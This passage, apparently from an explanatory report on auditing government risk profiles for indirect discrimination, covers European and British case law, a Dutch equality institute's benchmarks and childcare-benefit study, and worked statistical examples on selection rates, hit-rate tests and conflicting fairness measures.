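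The size of the gap made it easier to accept rough data. If head teachers had overlooked half the Roma pupils in ordinary schools, the true Roma placement rate would have been about 34 per cent rather than 50, still around 18 times the rate for other children. If the original ratio had been 1.3, errors on that scale could have created or hidden the whole difference. Someone who challenges a profile with a modest effect therefore needs much better records than the applicants in *D.H.* had.

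### When statistics fail in Strasbourg

The Court had been more sceptical of statistics in *Hugh Jordan v. the United Kingdom* (2001), which concerned a man shot dead by police in Belfast. Although most of the people shot by the security forces in Northern Ireland came from the Catholic or nationalist community, the Court held that statistics could not in themselves reveal a discriminatory practice.

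The Court moved away from that position in two cases about women and men, *Hoogendijk v. the Netherlands* (2005), on Dutch disability benefits, and *Zarb Adami v. Malta* (2006), on jury service. In *Hoogendijk*, it held that a government must explain a neutral rule if undisputed official statistics indicate that the rule affects a clearly higher percentage of women than men. It reasoned that applicants would otherwise find indirect discrimination extremely difficult to prove. In *D.H.*, the Court extended this approach to figures that were neither official nor undisputed in every respect.

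*Hugh Jordan* may still matter for checks such as street stops that officers choose one by one, without a common instruction. The figures in that case described many separate shootings, and there was no general rule whose effect the Court could measure. But a large enough disparity in those stops could itself point to a common practice. A risk profile is a general rule, so *D.H.* fits it well.

Statistics were also insufficient in *Oršuš and Others v. Croatia* (2010), on Roma-only classes in two primary schools. In one of the schools most Roma pupils attended mixed classes, so the Grand Chamber found no general policy of separating them. It nevertheless found discrimination, by nine votes to eight. The schools said the separate classes were for pupils with a poor command of Croatian, but they had put only Roma children in them. Even without statistics on placement, that fact was enough to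 require an explanation.

Claimants often lack figures because the authority holds them. In *Schuch-Ghannadan* (2019), a researcher challenged the rules on fixed-term contracts at the Medical University of Vienna. The Court of Justice held that a claimant who cannot reasonably obtain specific figures may rely on general labour-market statistics. The Institute cites this case and a Strasbourg judgment, *Tapayeva v. Russia* (2021), as cases in which claimants relied on existing reports. It adds that people who are checked usually have no such report and know only about their own case.

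### Disparities that nobody can explain

Britain's Home Office required staff to pass a Core Skills Assessment before they could apply for promotion to certain grades. In 2010 a firm of occupational psychologists reported that the pass rate of black and minority ethnic candidates was 40.3 per cent of the white candidates' rate, and that of candidates aged 35 or over was 37.4 per cent of the younger candidates' rate. For each difference, the probability that it had arisen by chance was 0.1 per cent. The psychologists had grouped all non-white candidates together to make the analysis more reliable, and the tribunal left open whether this was appropriate.

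Mr Essop, an immigration officer, and 48 colleagues brought claims after failing a test whose pass rates differed between groups for reasons nobody knew. The Home Office argued that they first had to identify the reason for the difference. The Court of Appeal agreed, but the Supreme Court did not. Lady Hale, who wrote the judgment, pointed out that no version of the legislation had ever required an explanation. Claimants must show that the rule caused the disadvantage, but they need not show why it affects their group more. She gave the example of chess, where there is no generally accepted explanation for women's lower average grades, but requiring a high grade for a job would still put women at a disadvantage.

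The Home Office feared that people who had failed for unrelated reasons would benefit from the group's claim. Lady Hale replied that an employer can defeat an individual claim by showing, for example, that the candidate did not prepare or arrived at the wrong place. In this respect British law leaves more room for individual rebuttal than the Grand Chamber did in *D.H.*

The companion case was about which people to compare. Mr Naeem, an imam, worked as a prison chaplain on a pay scale that rose with length of service. In 2011 Muslim chaplains earned £31,847 on average and Christian chaplains £33,811. The Prison Service had hired Muslim chaplains on salaries only since 2002, which gave them less time to move up the scale. The Employment Appeal Tribunal compared only chaplains hired since 2002 and found no indirect discrimination. The Supreme Court held that the comparison must include everyone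 the pay scale affected. It also considered it irrelevant that the late hiring had nothing to do with the chaplains' beliefs. Mr Naeem still lost, because the Court left in place the finding that the Prison Service had justified the scale.

Under *Naeem*, a claimant challenging a profile can compare everyone the model scored, even if the authority proposes a narrower comparison. Suppose that a model selects people with low incomes, and that this group includes many people with a migration background. The model might treat everyone on a low income alike, just as the scale paid a Muslim and a Christian chaplain the same if they had the same start date and appraisals. But comparing only people on low incomes would hide the effect of selecting by income, which is the criterion in dispute. The authority can use its income figures to justify the profile, but it has to show that selecting by income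 is suitable and necessary.

### The Dutch benchmark and the childcare-benefit study

The Institute's 2025 framework sets a much lower threshold than *Seymour-Smith*. Indirect distinction arises as soon as a profile makes people more likely to be checked, because of their ethnicity or nationality, than they would be under random checks. If an authority can check 2,000 of 100,000 people, random selection gives each person a 2 per cent chance. A profile that raises this to 2.2 per cent for people with a migration background counts as indirect distinction under the framework, although the increase is only a tenth.

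A low threshold spares courts and auditors from arguing about what "considerably" means. The size of the effect still matters when an authority has to justify a profile, because the more it skews checks towards one group, the harder it is to defend as proportionate. However, under a low threshold authorities would have to justify nearly all profiles, because nearly every one raises some ethnic group's chance of being checked slightly above average. The definition also gives auditors no method for ruling out random variation when the observed difference is small. Courts can apply a stricter test because the Institute's opinions do not bind them.

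The Institute had itself used a more demanding standard in its 2022 study of the childcare-benefit scandal. In early 2021 it had received several dozen complaints that the tax administration's enforcement was discriminatory as well as harsh. It requested data on everyone who had received the allowance in 2014, a year that featured in many complaints, and 2018, the last full year before the highest administrative court began to curb the harsh enforcement. The first data took about five months to obtain, and for privacy reasons the researchers had to work inside the administration's own computer systems.

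One analysis compared people of foreign and Dutch descent in six enforcement processes. For each process, it counted how many people in each group had experienced the adverse outcome and how many had not. A standard significance test (chi-square) found an association between descent and the adverse outcome in every process. The analysis measured the strength of that association with the odds ratio, which divides the odds of the adverse outcome in one group by the odds in the other. The odds ratio is close to the selection ratio when an authority selects few people and larger when it selects many.

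| Process | Odds ratio, 2014 | Odds ratio, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk classification | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| "High allowance, high risk" rule | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| CAF, an anti-fraud programme | 16.10 | Cancelled |
| "Calculator" | 1.69 | 1.19 |
| Finding of intent or gross negligence | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| FSV, a blacklist | 5.25 | 3.90 |

The data behind the last two rows were weaker. The administration had not systematically recorded findings of intent or gross negligence, so researchers searched officials' notes on individual cases by hand. They estimated the descent of everyone on the blacklist using data on the listed people who had also received childcare allowance.

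Case law gave the Institute little guidance on how large a difference had to be, so it set its own threshold. In a hypothetical population that was half of Dutch and half of foreign descent, an odds ratio of 3.52 would mean that about 78 of every 100 people selected were of foreign descent, 28 more than in an even split. The Institute considered a shift of more than 25 percentage points significant, which corresponds to an odds ratio above 3. Every process except the "calculator" exceeded this threshold in each year for which there were data.

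For the "calculator", the shifts were about 13 points in 2014 and 4 in 2018. The Institute still found a disadvantage, relying on the alternative test in *Seymour-Smith*, under which a smaller gap can also count if it persists. This is the weakest part of the study, because two measurements four years apart are little evidence of persistence and the gap shrank considerably between them. Under the 2025 benchmark, the Institute would not have needed this argument, because any increase over random selection would have been enough.

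The study compared all people of foreign descent with people of Dutch descent. The tax administration could have relied on *Jyske Finans* to object that such a broad group is not an ethnic group. The Institute answered that European courts had accepted similar groups in earlier cases, and the later judgment on Danish housing supports that answer. The study also did not correct for income or the size of the allowance. Correcting for these could help explain why the "high allowance" rule selected more people of foreign descent, but under the reasoning in *Essop*, claimants do not have to explain a disparity.

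The Institute also took into account earlier investigations by other authorities and a finding by Statistics Netherlands that about half of the recognised victims were born abroad. It concluded that there was a presumption of indirect discrimination on the ground of race, which the tax administration would have to rebut in each complaint.

### Proof from common knowledge

None of these courts made statistics compulsory, and the Grand Chamber in *D.H.* expressly stated that an applicant can prove indirect discrimination without them. The Institute applies this to risk profiles by listing criteria whose link with ethnicity is generally known or reasonably plausible. The list includes postcode, language, income, family size, receipt of benefits, donations to a mosque and foreign number plates. If a profile uses language, postcode, income or vocational education, the Institute assumes indirect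 distinction and requires a justification without first asking for figures.

British tribunals also rely on common knowledge. In *Dobson v North Cumbria Integrated Care NHS Foundation Trust* (2021), a community nurse lost her job after refusing to work occasional weekends because she cared for three children. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that she did not have to prove that women do more childcare than men, since this was well known. But it added that such knowledge does not settle every case, because a tribunal must still consider how the particular rule interacts with childcare.

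The same caution applies to the Institute's list. A known correlation between a criterion and a group does not establish that the profile works against the group. Receipt of benefits correlates with migration background in the population as a whole, but it cannot distinguish between people in a welfare office's files, because all of them receive benefits. Income correlates with origin too, but a tax profile that selects people with high incomes would probably select fewer people with a migration background. A claimant therefore needs to know both whether and how the profile uses the criterion. Journalists had the Rotterdam model itself, so they could show that poor Dutch language skills raised a person's score.

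Common knowledge is most useful as evidence against simple, published rules, such as extra home visits in three named districts where most residents have a migration background. It is much less useful against a criterion such as distance from the parental address in the Dutch student-grant profile. The education agency itself had missed that criterion's unequal effect.

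## How an audit measures unequal selection

When an auditor cannot tell from a criterion whom it will affect, the auditor has to count how many members of each group the profile selects. In an invented example, a benefits authority has 100,000 claimants, 20,000 in ethnic group A and 80,000 in group B. Its risk profile selects 5,000 claimants for investigation, 1,800 from group A and 3,200 from group B. The selection rate is the share of a group's members whom the profile selects, here 9 per cent of group A and 4 per cent of group B. Dividing the higher rate by the lower gives a selection ratio of 2.25, so a member of group A is more than twice as likely to be investigated as a member of group B.

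### Counting the right people

An auditor who uses the wrong reference population can get a very different ratio from the same 5,000 files. Here the reference population is all 100,000 claimants, since the authority could have checked any of them. An auditor without figures on the claimants' origin might instead use the national population, in which group A makes up 10 per cent. Group A accounts for 36 per cent of the people selected, or 3.6 times its share of the national population, and group B for 64 per cent, or 0.71 times its share. The ratio between the groups then appears to be about 5, more than twice the true figure, because members of group A claim benefits more often than other people, regardless of the profile.

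The population used to calculate selection rates can also be too narrow. Suppose the profile selects only people who live alone, and that 16,000 members of group A and 34,000 members of group B live alone. Among these 50,000 people, the selection rates are 11.3 per cent for group A and 9.4 per cent for group B, and the ratio falls to 1.2. Whether 1.2 is the right ratio depends on the rule being checked. If investigators are looking for undeclared partners, claimants who have registered a partner cannot break the rule and do not belong in the count. If they are looking for undeclared savings, which anyone can have, living alone is just one of the profile's criteria, and leaving out everyone else hides most of its effect.

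Comparing selection rates within an authority's data cannot reveal that a group is missing from the data, because a missing group has no selection rate. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited Barcelona's public employment agency, which searches a database of job seekers and sends shortlists to employers. None of the roughly 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy that it examined from 2017 to 2022 involved anyone aged 55 or over, although that age group made up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force. An auditor of a risk profile faces the same problem if the authority removes a category of people, such as homeowners, before it calculates any scores.

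The auditor must also know who belongs to which group, which is difficult where the authority does not record ethnic origin.

### Measuring each stage

Suppose officials in the invented authority read the 5,000 files before anyone starts an investigation. They keep 80 per cent of the files from group A and 60 per cent of those from group B, which leaves 1,440 people from A and 1,920 from B. The final selection rates are 7.2 and 2.4 per cent, a ratio of 3. This is the profile's ratio of 2.25 multiplied by the officials' ratio of 1.33. An audit of the software alone would report 2.25 and miss the disparity the officials added.

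Officials can also cancel out a disparity in the profile's selections. If they kept 40 per cent of the files from group A and 90 per cent of those from group B, they would investigate 3.6 per cent of each group, but the profile would still select group A's files for review at more than twice the rate of group B's. If the officials later became less careful, the disparity would reappear in the investigations.

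In Barcelona, Galdón-Clavell divided the process into seven stages, from the employer's vacancy to the handover of the shortlist. Staff chose the search terms and picked the final candidates without recording their reasons. The agency had no record of the candidates that the search software left out, and the supplier did not disclose how the software matched people to vacancies. The audit could therefore measure unequal outcomes but could do little to separate the software's effect from that of the staff. It also found that the gap between men and women on the shortlists shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, a change that a single figure for the whole period would have hidden.

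### Which figure answers which legal question

In the remaining calculations, officials investigate everyone the profile selects and find a breach in 180 cases from group A and 384 from group B. For each group, let *N* be the number of people in the reference population, *S* the number selected and *H* the number found to have broken the rule.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B | Legal question |
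|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | *S* / *N* | 9% | 4% | How often does each group bear the burden of a check? |
| Selection ratio | rate of A / rate of B | 2.25 | | Does the profile put group A at a particular disadvantage? |
| Selection difference | rate of A − rate of B | 5 points | | How many people does the disparity affect? |
| Hit rate | *H* / *S* | 10% | 12% | Does the profile find breaches, and does it do so equally well for both groups? |
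| Share investigated without cause | (*S* − *H*) / *N* | 8.1% | 3.5% | How heavily does the profile burden people who did nothing wrong? |

The ratio and the difference can give very different impressions. If the authority made only 50 checks, 18 in group A and 32 in group B, the ratio would still be 2.25 but the difference would be 0.05 percentage points. The ratio is suited to assessing whether a group is worse off, while the difference matters more when a court weighs proportionality. In the example, the authority would have investigated 800 members of group A if it had applied group B's rate, so the disparity adds 1,000 investigations.

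European courts often compare the make-up of groups instead of rates. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, found two tests implicit in the judgments. Under one of them, there is demographic disparity if the protected group's share of the people worse off (*D*) is larger than its share of the people better off (*U*). In the example, group A makes up 36 per cent of those selected and 19.2 per cent of those not selected (18,200 of 95,000), so there is a disparity, as there always is when the selection ratio is above 1.

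The other test, which Wachter and colleagues call negative dominance, requires *D* > 50% > *U*. The example fails it because most of the people selected belong to group B. They trace this test to early cases on sex discrimination, in which the protected group was about half the population and both tests gave the same answer. The test works badly for minorities. They imagine a firm with 100 white and 10 black employees that adopts a rule harming all 10 black employees. Under negative dominance, the firm could escape the claim by also harming 10 white employees, a tenth of them. They therefore urge courts to use demographic disparity.

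Selection rates are the best measure of indirect discrimination because selection is itself the disadvantage, and because an auditor can calculate them without knowing who broke the rule. Von Ungern-Sternberg distinguishes "decision harm", which comes from a decision such as a tax audit, from "error harm", which falls on people the prediction gets wrong, such as honest taxpayers flagged for fraud. Selection rates measure decision harm, and the share investigated without cause measures error harm. Hit rates measure neither, because they leave out everyone who was not selected. A profile could have a hit rate of 12 per cent in both groups and still select group A ten times as often as group B. Hit rates matter when the authority tries to justify the profile by comparing it with random checks.

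### Chance and small groups

Even a profile unrelated to origin would rarely select exactly the same share of both groups. The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance. If both groups had the overall selection rate of 5 per cent, the standard error would be √(0.05 × 0.95 × (1/20,000 + 1/80,000)), or 0.17 percentage points. The actual difference of 5 percentage points is about 29 standard errors, and statisticians usually start to doubt chance as an explanation at about two. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' selection rates runs from about 2.1 to 2.4.

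With this many people, very small gaps are also statistically significant. Selection rates of 4.4 and 4.0 per cent, a ratio of only 1.1, would be about 2.6 standard errors apart. Wachter and colleagues compare this with medicine, where a treatment can have a statistically significant effect that makes no practical difference to patients. An audit therefore has to report the size of the gap as well as the significance test, and legal standards differ on how large the gap must be.

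In small groups, by contrast, a real disparity can be hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose that a third group has 200 claimants and the profile selects 12 of them. Their selection rate is 6 per cent, 1.5 times that of group B. But if their true chance of selection were 4 per cent, like group B's, the profile would still select 12 or more of them about 11 per cent of the time. The auditor therefore cannot conclude from these figures that the profile treats the two groups differently, or that it treats them equally. The auditor can pool several years of data or combine the group with others, as the Home Office's psychologists did with all non-white candidates, but combining groups can hide differences between them.

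Galdón-Clavell reported each ratio with a significance test and the size of the group. Non-binary candidates in Barcelona reached the shortlist at 0.295 times the rate of men, but the data included only 285 non-binary candidates. Here being selected is an advantage, so a ratio below 1 is unfavourable. The audit's benchmark for adverse impact was 0.80, which comes from United States hiring guidelines and has no counterpart in EU or Spanish law.

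### Groups within groups

A profile can treat men and women equally overall, and still select women from one ethnic group far more often than anyone else. Suppose that half of each group in the invented example are women:

| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,300 of 10,000 (13%) | 500 of 10,000 (5%) | 1,800 of 20,000 (9%) |
| Group B | 1,200 of 40,000 (3%) | 2,000 of 40,000 (5%) | 3,200 of 80,000 (4%) |
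| All | 2,500 of 50,000 (5%) | 2,500 of 50,000 (5%) | 5,000 of 100,000 (5%) |

An audit by sex finds no gap. An audit by ethnic origin finds the ratio of 2.25 but does not show that the whole disparity is among women, for whom the ratio is 4.3, while men of both groups have the same rate. The Barcelona audit found a similar pattern: men and women did equally well overall, but women aged 46 to 55 reached the shortlist at 0.77 times the rate of the comparison group.

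Meding (2025) notes in *It's complicated* that it is still unclear whether the EU's Court of Justice recognises intersectional discrimination, which arises from a combination of characteristics, as a separate form of discrimination. A woman from group A in the table above does not need that recognition, because she can rely on the ethnic disparity alone. She would need it if the profile selected men from group A so rarely that the group's overall rate matched group B's.

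Under negative dominance, a company could divide women into black, white and Asian women and argue that none of these groups forms a majority of the people worse off. Wachter and colleagues call this tactic "divide and conquer". Demographic disparity prevents it, because each subgroup can have its own claim whatever its size. But an auditor who tests many subgroups is likely to find some gaps by chance. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. Wachter and colleagues recommend testing a group on its own if there is good reason beforehand to expect bias against it, and otherwise using a test that combines the results.

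### Finding the criterion behind the gap

Once the auditor has established a disparity, the next task is to find which part of the profile produces it. For each criterion, the auditor needs to know how common it is in each group and how much it raises the chance of selection. Suppose that 14,000 members of group A and 16,000 members of group B meet one criterion of the invented profile:

| | Group A | Group B |
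|---|---|---|
| Meets the criterion | 1,680 of 14,000 (12%) | 1,920 of 16,000 (12%) |
| Does not meet it | 120 of 6,000 (2%) | 1,280 of 64,000 (2%) |
| All | 1,800 of 20,000 (9%) | 3,200 of 80,000 (4%) |

People who meet the criterion are six times as likely to be selected as people who do not, and 70 per cent of group A meet it compared with 20 per cent of group B. The criterion accounts for the entire gap in selection rates, because both groups have the same rate among people who meet it and the same rate among people who do not.

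Real profiles are harder to analyse. The auditor can run the profile again without one criterion and see how the ratio changes, much as Lighthouse Reports did when it changed only the language inputs of the Rotterdam model. If two criteria overlap, such as postcode and language, removing either one may change little because the other still selects the same people, so the auditor has to remove both. The Institute wants authorities to measure how much each criterion contributes to finding breaches, so that they can drop any that causes a disparity and adds little. When the claimants' origin is unknown, software can instead search for clusters of people whom a profile treats differently, as in the audit of the Dutch student-grant profile.

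### Adjusting for other factors

The last table can support two opposite conclusions. An authority could cite the first two rows to argue that the profile treats the groups identically once the auditor takes the criterion into account, while a claimant could cite the last row to argue that the criterion itself disadvantages group A. Who is right depends partly on what the criterion is.

Suppose the criterion is irregular earnings. Claimants whose wages change every month have to report each change, so they have more opportunities to make mistakes. Adjusting for earnings then shows that a relevant difference between the groups, not some other feature of the profile, explains the gap. Now suppose the criterion is residence in one of three districts. The numbers are the same, but adjusting for district compares people in the targeted districts only with each other, which removes the effect at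 issue in the discrimination claim.

Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, describe the errors that result from adjusting for too few factors or too many. Omitted-variable bias arises when the auditor leaves out a relevant factor, such as the payment history a bank used in deciding on loans, and mistakes its effect for discrimination. Included-variable bias arises when the auditor adjusts for a factor that has no legitimate role in the decision. Their example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the United States Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high-school diploma for promotion although the diploma had little relation to job performance. Adjusting for diplomas would have shrunk the racial gap, even though the diploma requirement caused it. Similarly, if banks refused mortgages in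 minority neighbourhoods, an auditor who adjusted for neighbourhood would find no racial discrimination.

To avoid both errors, Jung and colleagues propose adjusting for each person's risk instead of a long list of characteristics. The auditor uses all the available data to estimate how likely each person is to have broken the rule, then compares the selection rates of people with the same estimated risk. Finally, the auditor tests how much an unrecorded factor could change the result. A factor affects the comparison only to the extent that it predicts a breach. If living in the three districts does not predict fraud, residents and non-residents have the same risk, and the ratio stays at 2.25. If irregular earnings do predict errors, the ratio shrinks.

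One study applied the method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers searched black and Hispanic people for weapons more often than white people with the same estimated risk of carrying one. The gap was substantially larger than in an ordinary analysis that adjusted for all the recorded factors. But the method depends on good risk estimates, and a benefits authority would first need outcomes from random checks to produce them.

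For an indirect-discrimination claim, the unadjusted ratio should come first, in line with *Essop* and *Naeem*. An adjusted figure belongs mainly to the authority's justification. Adjustment is also legitimate if the factor adjusted for determines who could have broken the rule, as with undeclared partners, or if the auditor wants to know whether something beyond a known criterion, such as the officials' choices, adds to the gap.

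Wachter and colleagues nevertheless want adjusted figures as standard evidence. Their proposed measure, conditional demographic disparity, builds on an earlier one by Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders. The auditor divides the population by a chosen factor *R* and repeats the comparison of *D* and *U* within each part. Any part where *D* > *U* has conditional disparity. In the invented example, group A makes up 46.7 per cent of both the selected and the unselected among people who meet the criterion, and 8.6 per cent of both among those who do not. The conditional disparity is therefore zero.

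In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44 per cent of the men who applied for graduate study and 35 per cent of the women. In public data on six departments, women made up 46 per cent of the rejected applicants and 32 per cent of those admitted. But women had applied more often than men to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. After weighting each department by its number of applicants, women made up 40 per cent of those rejected and 42 per cent of those admitted.

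The measure gives the size of a disparity but does not determine whether it is legal. Wachter and colleagues leave it to the courts to decide which factors to adjust for and how large a gap is acceptable. The choice of factors matters more for risk profiles than in the Berkeley case, where applicants chose their own departments. An authority chooses the criteria of its profile, so adjusting for them accepts the disputed rule without testing it. In *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023) applied the adjusted and unadjusted measures to three standard datasets and trained models under a constraint meant to reduce bias. The results differed between datasets, and they concluded that whether a system is legally fair depends on the case and its justification.

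Comparing *D* with *U* also makes disparities against small groups look minor. If group A were 1 per cent of the claimants, with the same selection rates of 9 and 4 per cent, it would make up 2.2 per cent of the people selected and 0.9 per cent of those not selected. The gap would be 1.3 percentage points instead of nearly 17, although each member's disadvantage would be the same. An audit that reports *D* and *U* should therefore also give the selection ratio.

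### The hit-rate test and its errors

The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing the results of decisions instead of their frequency (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016, *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*). In his lending example, if minority borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the bank has probably been accepting only exceptionally reliable minority applicants. In searches and investigations, by contrast, a lower hit rate for a group suggests that the authority needed less reason to select its members. In the invented example, the hit rates of 10 per cent for group A and 12 per cent for group B would suggest a lower threshold for group A. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from the selection rates, since the two hit rates are only about 2.1 standard errors apart.

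Comparing the hit rates of two groups to test for bias can mislead even when the data are perfect. The threshold is the lowest risk at which the authority investigates, but a hit rate is the average risk of everyone at or above it. Suppose that the authority investigates everyone with a risk of at least 10 per cent, whatever their origin. In group A, 1,800 people have a risk of exactly 10 per cent. In group B, 2,400 people have a risk of 10 per cent and 800 have a risk of 18 per cent. The authority finds 180 breaches in group A and 384 in group B, which are hit rates of 10 and 12 per cent. Group A's lower hit rate suggests bias against that group, although the threshold was the same for both.

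The test can also miss a double standard. Suppose the authority investigates members of group A if their risk is at least 5 per cent, but members of group B only if their risk is at least 10 per cent. It selects 1,800 people from group A, 900 with a risk of 5 per cent and 900 with a risk of 19 per cent, so the group's hit rate is 12 per cent. If group B's hit rate is also 12 per cent, the test finds no difference, although the authority would not have investigated the 900 lower-risk people if they had belonged to group B.

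Simoiu and colleagues call this infra-marginality and developed a statistical model that estimates the bar itself. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest police departments in North Carolina and concluded that the simple test can mislead in practice as well as in theory. Jung and colleagues object that the model's estimates depend partly on its assumptions about how risk is distributed, and that the model is hard for non-specialists to use.

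The method in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) is easier to apply. It combines selection rates with hit rates and finds discrimination only when both point to the same group. In simulations, it nearly always identified the right group, while the standard hit-rate test often found discrimination where there was none or against the wrong group. But the combined test was more often inconclusive when rates of rule-breaking differed more between groups. It also assumes that the balance between the groups shifts steadily in one direction as risk rises. The 800 high-risk people in group B break that assumption, so here the test would wrongly find bias against group A.

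An authority that has kept its risk scores can avoid much of the difficulty by comparing hit rates only among people just above the cut-off. If members of group A in that band break the rule less often than members of group B with the same scores, the model overstates group A's risk. That finding would weaken the authority's justification, but an audit can show that the profile selects group A more often without it.

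### Why the measures cannot all be equal

An authority cannot design a profile that is equal on every measure if the groups break the rule at different rates, except in special cases such as a profile that never selects an honest person. Meding credits the mathematical results to Chouldechova (2017) and Kleinberg and colleagues (2016).

Let *p* be the share of a group that breaks the rule, *d* the share of its rule-breakers whom the profile finds, and *h* the hit rate. The profile finds *d* × *p* of the group. For each breach it finds, it also selects (1 − *h*)/*h* people who did nothing wrong. Dividing by the honest share of the group, 1 − *p*, gives the share of honest people whom the authority investigates:

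*f* = *d* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *h*)/*h*

If *d* and *h* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, *f* must differ too. Suppose random checks find rule-breaking in 8 per cent of group A and 3 per cent of group B. Each profile below leads to 5,000 checks, and each cell gives group A's figure, then group B's.

| Profile | Selection rate | Hit rate | Rule-breakers found | Honest people investigated |
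|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented profile | 9% / 4% | 10% / 12% | 11% / 16% | 8.8% / 3.6% |
| Equal hit rates and detection | 10% / 3.8% | 12% / 12% | 15% / 15% | 9.6% / 3.4% |
| Equal detection and burden on honest people | 5.4% / 4.9% | 22% / 9% | 15% / 15% | 4.6% / 4.6% |
| Equal selection and hit rates | 5% / 5% | 12% / 12% | 7.5% / 20% | 4.8% / 4.5% |

The last three profiles each find 600 breaches. The one with equal hit rates and equal detection investigates honest members of group A 2.8 times as often as honest members of group B, though it may look fair to an official who thinks about accuracy. The profile that investigates honest people in both groups at the same rate has a wide gap in hit rates. The profile with equal selection rates and equal hit rates is far more likely to catch a rule-breaker from group B than one from group A.

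Because fairness measures can conflict, an authority can usually find one on which its profile looks fair, a practice Meding calls "fairness hacking". This is harder if the auditor names the main measure before seeing the results. For indirect discrimination, that measure is the selection rate. If the ratio between two groups' selection rates is 2.25, equal hit rates do not disprove the disparity, although they may help the authority justify it. If the authority relies on rates of rule-breaking for that justification, those rates must come from random checks.

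## Who must prove what, and what the authority must disclose

Calculating selection rates requires the authority's files, but a person under investigation has only a letter or the memory of a home visit. In the invented example, none of the 1,800 people selected from group A can tell from their own case whether they would still have been selected if group A's rate had been as low as group B's. Because the authority holds the files needed to show the difference in rates, European law does not leave the whole burden of proof with the claimant.

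### The order of proof

Under Article 8 of the race equality directive, the claimant must first establish facts from which a court may presume direct or indirect discrimination. The burden of proof shifts to the authority only if the claimant does this, and the authority must then prove that it did not breach the principle of equal treatment.

The claimant must prove the facts, but a court may presume the conclusion. For example, a claimant who shows that a welfare profile adds points for poor Dutch language skills does not also have to prove that people of foreign origin face more checks.

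The Institute describes two ways for the authority to respond. It can refute the presumption, for example by showing that the claimant used the wrong reference population and that the profile selects both groups at the same rate. Or it can accept that the profile treats the groups unequally and prove that this is justified. It cannot justify the treatment if the presumption is one of direct discrimination by ethnic origin, so it must then show that origin played no part. An authority that has never measured its profile's effects will struggle to refute the presumption, because a lack of figures counts against the authority once the burden of proof has shifted.

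The directive limits the rule. It does not apply to criminal procedure, and states need not apply it where the court itself investigates the facts, as many administrative courts do. Nor does the directive cover income-tax or border checks. There claimants can turn to the European Court of Human Rights, which also shifts the burden once an applicant has produced sufficient initial evidence, as in *D.H.*

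### Raising a presumption without the authority's data

The Danish company Danfoss paid everyone in a wage grade the same basic wage and added individual supplements for flexibility, training and seniority. Employees knew what they earned but not how the company set the supplements. Their union compared the pay of 157 workers and found that men earned 6.85 per cent more on average than women in the same grades. In *Danfoss* (1989), the European Court of Justice held that if a pay system completely lacks transparency, a woman need only show that women's average pay is lower than men's across a relatively large number of employees. The employer must then prove that its system does not discriminate.

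By analogy with *Danfoss*, a claimant who faces a secret profile would not have to identify the criterion that causes the disparity. But secrecy alone did not shift the burden in that case, since the union also had figures for a group of workers. People an authority has checked seldom know one another and have no union to collect their cases.

Claimants who cannot get such figures can use general labour-market statistics under *Schuch-Ghannadan*. Austrian law allowed universities to employ researchers on successive fixed-term contracts for up to six years if they worked full time and eight if they worked part time. The claimant used national labour-market figures to argue that the longer limit disadvantaged women, because more women work part time. The case arose under the EU's directive on sex equality at work, whose rule on the burden of proof matches that of the race directive. However,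 general statistics help only a claimant who knows which criterion to challenge. The Austrian limits were in a published statute, but a welfare recipient may not know whether a model uses part-time work.

An authority can also refuse to answer questions. Thompsons' *Selection for interview* describes the case of Galina Meister, who had a Russian degree in systems engineering that Germany recognised. In 2006 she applied for a job as an experienced software developer. The company rejected her, advertised the job again and rejected her again, without an interview or a reason. She suspected discrimination by sex, age and ethnic origin and asked whether the company had hired someone else. According to the press release *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), the Court of Justice found that she had no right to this information, but that a refusal to give any access to it may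 count towards a presumption of discrimination. The German courts could also consider that the company did not dispute her qualifications and had never invited her to an interview.

Meister still lost in 2013, when Germany's Federal Labour Court decided that her evidence, including the refusal to disclose information, did not support a presumption of discrimination. A refusal therefore strengthens other evidence, but the two together may still not be enough. A claimant who knows only that an authority checked them once and would not explain why has a weaker case than Meister had.

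Evidence about how an organisation works can take the place of figures. In *Wa Baile v. Switzerland* (2024), a man complained that Swiss police had checked his identity because of his skin colour, while the officers said he had behaved suspiciously. The European Court of Human Rights noted that the police lacked adequate training and procedures against ethnic profiling, although several reports had described such profiling as a structural problem. Partly for this reason, the Court shifted the burden of proof to Switzerland, which could not show that skin colour had played no part. In *Basu v. Germany* (2022), the Court had already required an effective investigation when someone has an arguable claim of this kind. The Institute infers that authorities must collect or secure data on whom their officers select, since otherwise nobody can test such a claim.

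### Payment screening at two Dutch banks

In 2024 the Institute gave opinions against two Dutch banks, ING and de Volksbank. Banks are private companies, but the Dutch Equal Treatment Act puts the same burden of proof on a bank as on a welfare office.

Banks must keep money from people on European sanctions lists. ING's software searched payments for parts of the listed names, allowing for typing errors, and an employee then decided whether to block a payment and question the customer. The Institute's press release, *ING discriminates against two customers by blocking and verifying payments* (2024), describes the two cases. One man moved €100 from another bank to his own ING account and put his brother's Arabic-sounding surname in the description. ING blocked the payment and asked for the brother's full name, address and date of birth. It did the same when he made another transfer. ING also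 repeatedly blocked payments by a woman who had mentioned her husband's name, and each time asked her for the same details about him.

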